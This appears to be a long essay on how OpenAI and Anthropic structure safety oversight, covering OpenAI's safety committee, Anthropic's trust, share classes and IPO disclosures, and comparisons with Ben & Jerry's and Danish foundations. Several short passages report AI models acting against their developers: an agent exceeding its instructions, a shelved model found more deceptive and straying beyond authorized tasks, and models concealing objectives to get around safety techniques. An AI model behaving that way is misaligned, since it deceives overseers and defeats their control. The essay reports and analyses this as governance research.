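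Tyler Whitmer, who signed Not For Private Gain's 2026 report, is also a lawyer for Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups in their separate case against OpenAI and its competitors. The report credits OpenAI on several points and mostly cites public documents, but it is not a neutral source.

### The two Astra decisions

OpenAI did slow down after the July incident. In August it decided that Astra, its next major model, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, and it paused a significant number of training and evaluation jobs until they met stricter security requirements. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the critical level, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

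OpenAI made this assessment under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model is safe enough to release. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was supposed to update the framework before any model became this capable, but was instead choosing safeguards as it went along. The framework dated from April 2025 and did not yet mention the SSC's power to stop a release. OpenAI had announced in August that it would adopt new safeguards and update the framework, so by then it accepted at least part of the criticism.

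In the second decision, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 28 September 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

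This is the closest real example of the release-delay case. OpenAI had scheduled a model for release, found a safety problem and gave up whatever it would have earned by releasing it in October. The rule would require such a delay if the directors thought the model was too dangerous.

However, an ordinary company might have done the same, because after July, releasing an agent known to exceed its instructions would have been bad for business as well as dangerous. OpenAI's public explanation came from its safety chief rather than the SSC, so it is unclear whether the committee played any part. A better test of the rule would be a model that passed the company's own tests and was expected to be very profitable, but still worried the committee. Kolter's two delays may have been cases of this kind, but it is impossible to say without details.

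### A new director, an annual report and a stock market listing

The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least one director besides Kolter served only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI met that deadline on 9 September by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at the company. He also joined the SSC. The campaign website *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum, since nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

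The overlap creates less conflict on safety than on other questions, because the rule tells a director to consider only the mission, whichever board she is sitting on. But the same nine people have a large say in which questions the rule covers. Not For Private Gain also counted six directors with commercial links to OpenAI or its market, including Taylor, whose company Sierra builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. The rule forbids directors to take such interests into account on safety, but it does not require them to give those interests up.

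Christiano would be an unusual choice if OpenAI wanted a quiet committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He was joining because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion, and he said outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they could verify.

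Outsiders may soon have a little more evidence to judge by. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on the day California sued, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate the company's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. These four organizations could supply some of the expertise that the SSC seems to lack, though they are not the committee's own staff.

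OpenAI had not published the first of its yearly reports on the mission by early September 2026. The first anniversary of the restructuring passed on 28 October, and it is unclear whether the report has appeared since September. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to use the report to define "safety and security" and to explain when the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had intervened and what the committee knew before the July incident.

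The group also wanted to know what would happen if OpenAI sold shares to the public. *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (Associated Press, 2026) reported in June that the company had filed preliminary documents for an offering. In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" because of the company's work on safety and alignment, according to *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to wait, since it would have been selling shares during several investigations.

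A public listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. OpenAI would need the Foundation's consent to weaken the Class N shares, and would have to notify the attorney general first. The SSC's approval right is in a separate contract. The memorandum requires OpenAI to send the attorney general any material amendment to that contract promptly, but not to get his permission. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both sets of powers would survive a listing.

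## How does Anthropic's trust divide control, and what are shareholders told?

Anthropic lets people with no financial stake in the company choose most of its directors, rather than ranking the interests that directors must balance. Its directors have only the ordinary balancing duty of a public benefit corporation (PBC), whereas OpenAI's directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests when they decide safety questions.

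### Why Anthropic added a trust

These people are the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). When Anthropic explained the trust in 2023, it began with externalities, the costs and benefits of a deal that fall on people outside it. Customers, workers and suppliers can demand terms that reflect how a company might affect them, but the general public has no contract with the company. Anthropic thought AI might create externalities on an unprecedented scale, and that laws and social norms had not caught up.

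PBC status allowed the directors to consider these effects. But only stockholders could elect, remove or sue directors, and companies often pay directors in stock. A director could legally give up $10 billion for the public's safety, but she would answer only to the stockholders who lost the money.

Anthropic created "a different kind of stockholder", a trust that holds a special class of stock, Class T, with the right to elect and remove some of the directors. Its five trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The company chose the first five, and trustees must consult its directors and chief executive about later appointments, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design the trust. Trustees can ask the company for any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, though it may withhold some, such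 as customers' confidential data.

The LTBT is a purpose trust, so its trustees pursue a goal rather than serve particular beneficiaries. Their goal is to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances the three interests its directors must weigh, so a trustee who gave no weight to stockholders would depart from the trust's purpose. Because there are no beneficiaries to sue a trustee who departs from that purpose, the trust agreement gives the right to sue to the company and to groups of large, long-term stockholders, but not to the public.

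Anthropic changed the wording of its stated public benefit before it set up the trust. Willison (2026) found that the company promised AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" in its 2021 certificate of incorporation, while later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. The newer wording may help a trustee who wants to give up some benefits now to avoid a disaster later.

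Anthropic expected the trustees to focus on extreme events rather than ordinary commercial decisions, for example by making sure that the company's leaders tested future models for catastrophic risks instead of simply racing to release them. A reader commenting on *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a sceptical post from 2024, suggested that the trust might exist less to restrain Anthropic's leaders than to free them from shareholders' complaints when they put something else ahead of profit. It could do both, since directors whom investors cannot remove can protect a chief executive who wants to delay a release and can also stop one who wants to rush it.

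### How the trustees used their seats

The trustees could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, and finally three. Anthropic phased in this power because it wanted time to correct an experimental design, and because it thought a young company worked best when it had few people to consult. The last step was due by May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, if that came sooner. The fundraising condition set the date, and the trust gained the right to elect a majority in November 2024, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post about documents its author had obtained from the State of Delaware.

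The trustees were slow to use this right. They had planned to elect their first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce their choice, the software executive Jay Kreps, until May 2024. *The Trust*, an anonymous essay, dates the trustees' appointment of a board majority to 14 April 2026, when they appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. By then the board had seven seats, and the trust could fill four of them.

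Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, and under the certificate then in force the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would break a tie. The seat was still empty in early October, as loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post, pointed out. In the trust's first three years, its choices therefore outnumbered the other directors for only a few weeks. (Directors do not necessarily vote with whoever appointed them, so this matters less if the board usually agrees.)

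Of the five original trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained in October 2026. The other trustees at that time were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. One seat was vacant. In January, Anthropic (2026) had announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, but by October he was no longer a trustee.

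Mowshowitz (2026) calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus. The trust's current membership supports his view. The trustees are accomplished and would probably notice if managers misled them, but none is an AI safety researcher. The original trustees included one, Paul Christiano, who left in April 2024 and now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

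### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when the company was worth about $4 billion. The policy required stronger safeguards as Anthropic's models became more capable. Anthropic wrote that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models' capabilities outpaced the safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay about the policy, says people compared it to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them.

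On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Mowshowitz found much the same position in the October prospectus. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. The anonymous essay on the trust also criticizes the old rule because a company that must stop at a certain level of danger has a reason to misreport how close it is.

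Anthropic's argument should carry some weight even with people who care only about safety, because a pause that merely moved customers to a less careful lab might do nothing for the people at risk. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and made the commitment anyway. It may have hoped that they would follow its example and later concluded that they wouldn't. The potential cost to stockholders had also risen. In 2023 a pause could have cost them at most about $4 billion, the value of the whole company. By May 2026 the company was worth $965 billion.

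The trust could not have prevented the change by itself. The board had to consult the trustees before amending the policy, but the trustees had no veto, and their appointees did not yet hold most of the board's seats. Their appointees gained a majority seven weeks later. The trustees could then have pressed for the commitments to be restored, or looked for directors who wanted them back, but the commitments were not restored.

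Anthropic was free to withdraw a promise it had made voluntarily, and nobody at the company had the job of holding it to that promise. It was still bound by its duty of non-endangerment.

### Five classes of stock

Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic added a second source of control. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked existing shareholders to approve a special class of stock that would give its seven co-founders collective control over most corporate matters. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic described five classes of common stock.

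| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and other stockholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Full |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections of directors the trust does not choose | None |
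| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, but has no general vote | None |

Public investors can buy only Class A shares, and even voting together they could not outvote the founders' single Class F share. Issuing more stock does not dilute that share. The founders also keep its votes if they sell or give away most of their own holdings, and each has pledged to give away 80%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Giving away stock reduces a founder's financial reason to favour a quick release, but it also means someone with very little money left in the company could help control it.

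Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote the Class F share. If no majority agrees, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share lapses once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If only three were left, two of them could presumably direct 50.1% of the vote.

Once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that the directors would have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit even if someone not bound by the mission acquired the Class T share.

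The trust's role is narrower than its board majority suggests. Anthropic states in its prospectus that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). A Wall Street Journal report, published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), describes the trust as able to block important decisions. It seems able to do so mainly through the directors it elects. Before the offering, the certificate of incorporation entitled the trustees to advance notice of some major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. They also had five days to intervene before stock with half or more of the voting power changed hands.

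### Who can overrule the trust

The Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust's independence depends on who can change its powers. In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to change them. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders. They could also agree on one with the board, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also make changes without the trustees' consent, which Morley and colleagues called a failsafe to protect stockholders against the trustees.

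That supermajority increased as the trust gained power. Under the 2024 certificate, stockholders who wanted to change the trust's terms needed 75% of the general vote, rising to 85% in November 2025. Alternatively, they could win separate votes among three groups, which from November 2025 required 75% of the founders' voting stock, half of the Series A shares from an early funding round, and 75% of the other voting preferred shares. Three-quarters of the directors also had to agree. On a full board of seven, that would mean six, including at least three of the four chosen by the trust.

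These votes may not have been enough. The 2024 post also describes a clause that seemed to protect the trust for as long as its stock existed, and leaves open how the two clauses fit together. In the September 2026 version, loops found no way for other shareholders to override the trust, and inferred that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. That would make sense under Delaware law, which normally gives a class of stock its own vote on any amendment that would harm its special rights. The trust holds all of Class T, so other stockholders might need the trust agreement to let them replace the trustees or direct their vote. Fried and Reiter, whose views Fortune (2026) reported in June, also thought that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

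The public offering then changed who holds this power. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This would explain why Class E exists even though its holders get no money from it and vote only on a few specified matters. The 2024 thresholds must have changed, because they counted preferred shares by series, and companies normally convert preferred shares into common stock when they list.

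The trustees can still agree to changes. Without their agreement, changes seem to require the support of both the founders and the employees. Outside shareholders probably can't make changes on their own, because the Class F share outweighs all their votes. The failsafe once protected investors from the trustees, but it is now controlled mostly by the people who run Anthropic and work there.

Employees could use this power to protect the trust. If the founders became impatient with the trustees, they would have to persuade the staff, many of whom presumably joined because they cared about the mission. But employees also tend to own stock, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff quickly defeated a board whose actions threatened the company's future. Anthropic's employees can vote, so they would not have to threaten to resign as OpenAI's did. How well they protect the trust depends largely on what share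 of them the founders need to persuade, since 51% would be far easier to get than 85%.

The founders could also approve giving up PBC status without the employees, because their 50.1% would be enough unless Anthropic's certificate sets a higher threshold. But the board would have to propose the change first, and the trust elects most of the directors. The same should be true of a merger, so the founders and the trust can each block the other on both questions.

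### What the prospectus told buyers

Anthropic's prospectus makes a weaker statement about priorities than OpenAI's donation notice, which put the mission ahead of profit. The prospectus's cover page describes only the duty to balance. A buyer could reasonably conclude that her returns might sometimes come second, but not that they always would.

Anthropic warned that Class A holders generally could not affect the outcome of a vote or an election of directors, "regardless of how they vote". OpenAI's investors had no vote on management, but its notice did not mention this.

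Anthropic told buyers that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern. OpenAI's notice warned only about investors' returns. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it might therefore become less able to measure how well their behaviour matched its intentions.

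Anthropic also warned that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. Such an incident could bankrupt the company. Stockholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, but injured people might find that neither the company nor an insurer could compensate them. Investors learn of this danger from the warning, but it does nothing to protect the people most exposed to it.

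Nolan calls these perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company planning to go public, but Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in order to sound like a normal company. The two are making different comparisons. The warnings are extraordinary next to a software company's, but they look mild beside the views of Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

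The two companies' documents also have different legal effects. OpenAI's notice summarized a binding contract. A prospectus mainly discloses facts and risks, and companies have a strong legal reason to include every serious risk because buyers may sue over omissions. The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus did not require it to make its models safer. Its directors' duties come from the PBC statute and the certificate of incorporation, not the prospectus.

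### How buyers responded

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above its proposed range of $70 to $78 (Anthropic, 2026). The offering of 980 million shares raised about $81 billion, nearly all for the company and the rest for existing stockholders. Anthropic was also raising $26 billion by selling shares privately at the same price to buyers including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia. The total of $107.3 billion made it the largest listing on record, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at just over $97.

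The warnings clearly did not put off enough buyers to hurt the sale. It is harder to tell whether those who bought ignored the warnings or considered them first.

Investors could take the warning about control seriously and still have good reason to pay $83. Of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 41% had more than one class of stock. Lichtenberg cites research by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who found that technology companies with unequal voting rights had beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class of stock had trailed slightly.

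The catastrophe warning would hardly affect the price even if every buyer believed it. At $83 a share, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that made the shares worthless would reduce the value of each by less than a cent. A much larger chance of human extinction ought to matter more, but extinction would make an investor's other investments worthless to her too, so she has little financial reason to avoid this company in particular. We can therefore learn almost nothing from share prices about how likely buyers think extinction is.

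The price might be a little more evidence of what buyers expected from the mission. If they had thought that Anthropic would regularly give up a large part of its profits for safety, they would probably have paid less. But $83 is also consistent with buyers thinking that caution was good for business, or expecting growth so fast that even an expensive pause would leave them better off. The jump at the opening is even weaker evidence, because only about 5% of the company's shares were in the public offering and many investors wanted them.

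A costly safety decision would better test whether buyers expected Anthropic to act on its mission. If the company delayed a profitable model and its shares fell by much more than the expected loss from the delay, that would suggest buyers had not.

### A delay at Anthropic

In the release-delay case, waiting six months costs investors $10 billion, or about 55 cents per Anthropic share. On the first day of trading, the share price fell by roughly 26 times that amount between the open and the close.

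Anthropic's directors could choose to wait six months, and shareholders would have little power to punish them, because they could sell their shares but not elect a different board. The company also would not immediately need more of their money. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the offering, although it has committed to spend far more than that on computing power. OpenAI's investors got the structure they wanted because the company needed new funding. Anthropic's investors would have much less leverage over a six-month delay.

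Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the trustees could not order a delay if Amodei and the other managers wanted to release the model at once. They would first have to find out about the danger, perhaps by using their right to information. They could then urge their directors to vote for a delay, or replace any who refused. With all seven seats filled, the trust's four directors could outvote the other three. If one of the trust's seats were empty, the vote could be tied at three to three, and Amodei would have broken the tie under the rules in force before the offering. Replacing directors could also take longer than releasing a model, so the trust is better suited to choosing a cautious board in advance than to stopping a particular release.

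The trustees have no financial stake, so they would bear none of the $10 billion cost. Each founder owns about 240 million shares and would lose about $130 million, or around $27 million after giving away 80% of the stock. That is small compared with a founder's total holding, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. The trustees' purpose includes stockholders' interests, so they would still have to decide whether the delay was worth its cost, and they could reasonably disagree.

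Founders and employees would be unlikely to overrule the trust over 55 cents a share. But if the directors chosen by the trustees wanted to stop training new models for two years, and this halved the company's value, an employee with $5 million in stock would lose $2.5 million. If Mowshowitz is right, employees facing such losses could join the founders in voting to take away the trust's power.

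## What have other firms shown about guardians who can overrule investors?

Anthropic's trustees and the directors of OpenAI's foundation are mission guardians, people who can overrule investors for the sake of a mission. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) argue that guardians can do too much, though they accept that guardians may also do too little. The usual worry is that guardians will be too timid, because investors supply the money and employees own shares.

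A company can tie its chief executive's pay to profit, but it has no comparable way to reward guardians for benefiting humanity. If investors can't replace the guardians either, the guardians answer to nobody. Fried and Reiter argue that such people may impose heavy costs on investors and also set back the mission as they themselves understand it, a combination they call "double trouble". One of their two examples is the OpenAI board that fired Sam Altman in 2023 and had to take him back. The other is the board of an ice cream company. (Fried discloses that he gave expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of these disputes.)

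### How Ben & Jerry's divided control

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978, and it became known for its progressive politics as well as its ice cream. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value. In 2000 it was bought by the consumer goods company Unilever, which agreed to share control to win the deal.

Unilever appointed Ben & Jerry's chief executive and controlled its finance and operations. A separate board had "primary responsibility" for the company's historical social mission and the integrity of its brand. Independent directors held nine of the board's eleven seats. They chose their own successors and could be removed only if a majority of them requested it. The board could block any use of the Ben & Jerry's trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's essential integrity.

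For about twenty years the board and Unilever kept their arguments private. The board says that in 2008 it persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that the closure would have devastated the local economy. If that account is right, the board could sometimes protect the mission when Unilever was willing to accept the expense.

### The Israeli licence

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in Israeli-occupied territory. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. It said selling ice cream in the occupied territories was inconsistent with its values.

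A partial withdrawal was difficult because Israeli law bars companies from discriminating between customers by location. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, still added a promise that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board told NBC that this did not reflect its position.

Fried and Reiter think the board went beyond its mandate. The 2000 agreement allowed the mission to evolve only in ways consistent with its history, which they describe as sustainability, charity and opposition to growth hormones and genetically modified ingredients. The articles of incorporation also called the mission "nonpartisan". But the same articles, which the paper quotes in a footnote, referred to eliminating injustices in "local, national and international communities". The board could reasonably have read that as covering the West Bank. A mission this broad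 gives guardians a lot of room to decide what it requires, and one defined as what "benefits all of humanity" gives them even more.

Zinger sued, and in June 2022, before his licence ran out, Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the occupied territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The independent directors sued Unilever over the deal and settled in December. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or direct help for the farmers who grew them.

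The settlement led to more disputes. Unilever rejected the groups Mittal chose in 2023, and an arbitrator found its refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the directors sued again, accusing Unilever of withholding money and blocking public statements about Gaza. Unilever denied the claims.

By then Unilever had decided to spin off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, and it completed the separation in December 2025. Fried and Reiter suggest Unilever may have wanted to escape the guardians, and say the spin-off protects it from any further harm they might do. Unilever still has some exposure because it kept 19.9% of Magnum, according to Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026).

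Magnum set a retroactive nine-year term limit for independent directors, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two directors the parent had appointed.

On 21 August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims in the directors' lawsuit and part of an eighth. He ruled that the merger agreement did not give the independent directors or the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the brand's charity, a right to sue on the company's behalf. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that the directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments for themselves.

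Within a week the company named three new independent directors and said it intended to replace the foundation. Cohen argued that the company had added the directors improperly. A spokesperson said the appointments gave Ben & Jerry's the governance that the merger agreement required (Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The old foundation says it will close by the end of 2026 because Magnum cut its funding, an account Magnum disputes. The fight doesn't seem to have hurt sales much. They grew 9% in the first nine months of the year (Brady (2026), in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*).

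### What the dispute cost Unilever

Fried and Reiter write that Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. That is true, but it doesn't show how much of the loss the dispute caused.

They put the initial fall at almost $10 billion, when Unilever was worth about $150 billion. Three days after the licence announcement, Unilever published disappointing results. A news report cited in the paper's footnotes attributes a 6% fall in the shares to rising commodity prices, which hurt Unilever's profit margins. That fall would amount to about $9 billion, so the results alone could explain most of the initial loss.

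In her article on the paper, Gioino gives a larger figure, $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, and says the shares fell by more than a fifth in six months. A fifth of $150 billion is $30 billion, so the two figures don't quite match. Those six months included Unilever's unpopular £50 billion bid for the consumer health business of the drug company GSK, which became public in January 2022.

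At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Gioino puts the funds' holdings at almost $1 billion, or about 0.7% of Unilever's value. The sales may not have lowered the share price for long, since other investors could buy what the funds sold. In its settlement with the directors, Unilever promised a total of about $25 million over ten years. It also had to pay lawyers and deal with investigations and boycotts.

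Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in September 2022, after the GSK bid had failed and the activist investor Nelson Peltz had joined Unilever's board. Peltz had earlier told Jope to end the boycott, so the dispute may have contributed to Jope's departure.

Isolating the effect of the dispute would require comparing Unilever's shares with those of similar companies around the announcement, which Fried and Reiter don't do. The guardians clearly harmed Unilever, but nobody has shown that the dispute cost it close to $20 billion.

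### Too strong or too weak?

The other half of "double trouble" is that the guardians defeated their own purpose. Zinger began with a licence that could expire and ended with permanent rights, which was a bad result by the board's own standard. Fried and Reiter overstate slightly when they call it the opposite of what the directors wanted, because Zinger would probably have renewed his licence and kept selling if the board had done nothing, and he didn't get the English trademarks.

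Fried told Gioino that the guardians "could do whatever they wanted", regardless of the damage to Unilever, and that Unilever couldn't easily remove them. But Unilever changed the guardians' announcement, gave away the Israeli business and stopped funding the foundation, and Magnum then forced the guardians out. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, argues almost the opposite of Fried's view, that this kind of structure leaves a subsidiary's mission exposed to an unchecked parent. The August 2026 ruling supports that reading, since guardians who can't sue on the company's behalf have trouble enforcing its agreement.

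Fried and Reiter, writing before the ruling, replied that the directors were challenging their removal and that everyone had treated them as irremovable for over four years. This is a fair point about the harm the directors could do in the meantime. The board could start an expensive fight but could not win it. Similarly, OpenAI's board could dismiss Altman in 2023 but could not make the staff stay.

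This suggests that guardians need powers they can use without much help from the people they are overruling. A committee that refuses to approve a release may be better placed than a board that fires a popular chief executive, because the committee only needs the company to not release the model. Employees could still threaten to leave, but a six-month delay would give them less reason to than the firing would.

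### Guardians whom investors can remove

Fried and Reiter prefer the arrangement they found at Anthropic, a "kill switch" that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Guardians who know that investors can remove them should avoid decisions that nearly all investors strongly oppose. Fried and Reiter also doubt that investors would remove guardians when humanity was really in danger, and think that fear of public criticism or government intervention would restrain those who wanted to.

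Anthropic's certificate of incorporation also meant that some board decisions could require either the approval of 61% of the directors or the consent of a particular director elected by investors. The trust's four directors make up only 57% of the seven-member board, so they could not have made those decisions alone.

The obvious objection is that a guardian whom investors can remove will protect the mission only when doing so costs investors little. Fried and Reiter partly concede this, saying that a kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little. Their reassurance about real emergencies is also weaker than it sounds. In the release-delay case, the model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. If everyone in the world were equally exposed, an investor's own chance of dying would be about 1 in 80 million. She might sincerely think it unreasonable to give up $10 billion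 over a risk that small. Investors are most likely to leave the guardians alone when a danger is obvious and threatens everyone, but managers would probably stop in that case without being told.

If guardians can't be removed, nobody can correct them when they are wrong. A high voting threshold for removal is a reasonable compromise. If removal takes 85% of the votes, holders of just over 15% can block it. But this helps only if some large holders care enough about the mission to vote against their own financial interests.

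Fried and Reiter's description no longer fits Anthropic's share structure well. In May 2026 they noted that the seven co-founders, who each owned slightly less than 2%, might make it harder for other investors to use the kill switch. They expected a public offering to reduce this obstacle by diluting the founders' stakes. Instead, Anthropic gave its founders a fixed majority of the vote, and the founders and employees now seem to control the kill switch.

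Public investors may still benefit if founders and employees, who have a great deal of money in the company, restrain the trustees for their own reasons. But the trust is also supposed to check the founders and employees.

Brady reports that in late November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to tighten security and improve its safeguards. Dario Amodei announced the delay and said that no incident had prompted it. The delay shows that Anthropic's managers will sometimes slow down voluntarily, but a dispute between them and the trustees would be a harder test.

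### Have only three firms tried this?

Gioino writes that only three firms have ever installed guardians who can override investors in a for-profit company. Fried and Reiter themselves make the narrower claim that, as far as they can tell, Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only firms whose guardians started with a mission sharply at odds with investors' interests. They leave out Patagonia, Bosch and Mozilla because those companies have no outside investors.

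The broader version of Gioino's claim is wrong. When the news agency Reuters went public in 1984, a separate company held a single "Founders Share" that let it outvote all other shareholders to protect Reuters's editorial independence. A Reuters rule also barred any shareholder from owning 15% or more, but the guardians waived it so that the Thomson family could take control of the merged Thomson Reuters in 2008. Their chairman, Pehr Gyllenhammar, argued that the principles would be meaningless if Reuters was not strong enough to continue. OpenAI later gave a similar reason for changing its structure.

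In 2023, Tony's Chocolonely, a Dutch chocolate company with outside investors, gave a special share to a foundation whose "mission guardians" can block changes to the company's mission.

Fried and Reiter could fairly answer that these missions seldom conflict sharply with profit, since readers pay for independent news and some customers pay more for ethical chocolate. But their claim then depends heavily on how they define a sharp conflict. The Reuters case also supports the older worry, because the guardians gave way when the company's future seemed to depend on their doing so. With so few cases, it is hard to say whether timid or reckless guardians are the greater danger.

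### DeepMind's attempt

DeepMind, a London AI lab, tried and failed to get a similar arrangement. When Google bought the lab in 2014, it agreed to create an ethics board. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for more independence, including a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they did not think a single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab.

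Google had little reason to agree. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt that year. Ben & Jerry's had secured its independent board as a condition of being sold, when Unilever still needed its consent, but DeepMind was asking for its most important protections after the sale, when Google already controlled it and paid its bills. DeepMind never got its guardians, so we can't know whether they would have worked.

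### Companies that foundations control

Foundations also control many companies in Denmark, including some of the largest, such as the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of the company's shares but 77% of the votes, because its shares carry extra votes. The Carlsberg Foundation is in a similar position, and other shareholders cannot vote either foundation out.

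Research led by Steen Thomsen at Copenhagen Business School found that about 60% of Danish foundation-owned companies survive for at least 40 years, compared with about 10% of other companies. Some of this difference may come from selection, since founders are more likely to leave a company to a foundation if it is already doing well. Studies have generally found that foundation-owned companies perform about as well financially as companies with ordinary owners.

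Hansmann and Thomsen found in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021) that these companies performed better where the foundation kept some distance from management. At OpenAI, most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

Fried and Reiter don't think these companies should reassure OpenAI's investors. The Novo Nordisk Foundation exists to give the company a stable basis and to fund research and humanitarian work, and it needs the company's profits to pay for them. The trust that controls Hershey, the American chocolate company, likewise needs Hershey's money to run a school. So guardians and investors at both companies mostly want the same thing. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk's shares had fallen sharply, the foundation used its control to push for a faster overhaul, and the chairman and six other directors left.

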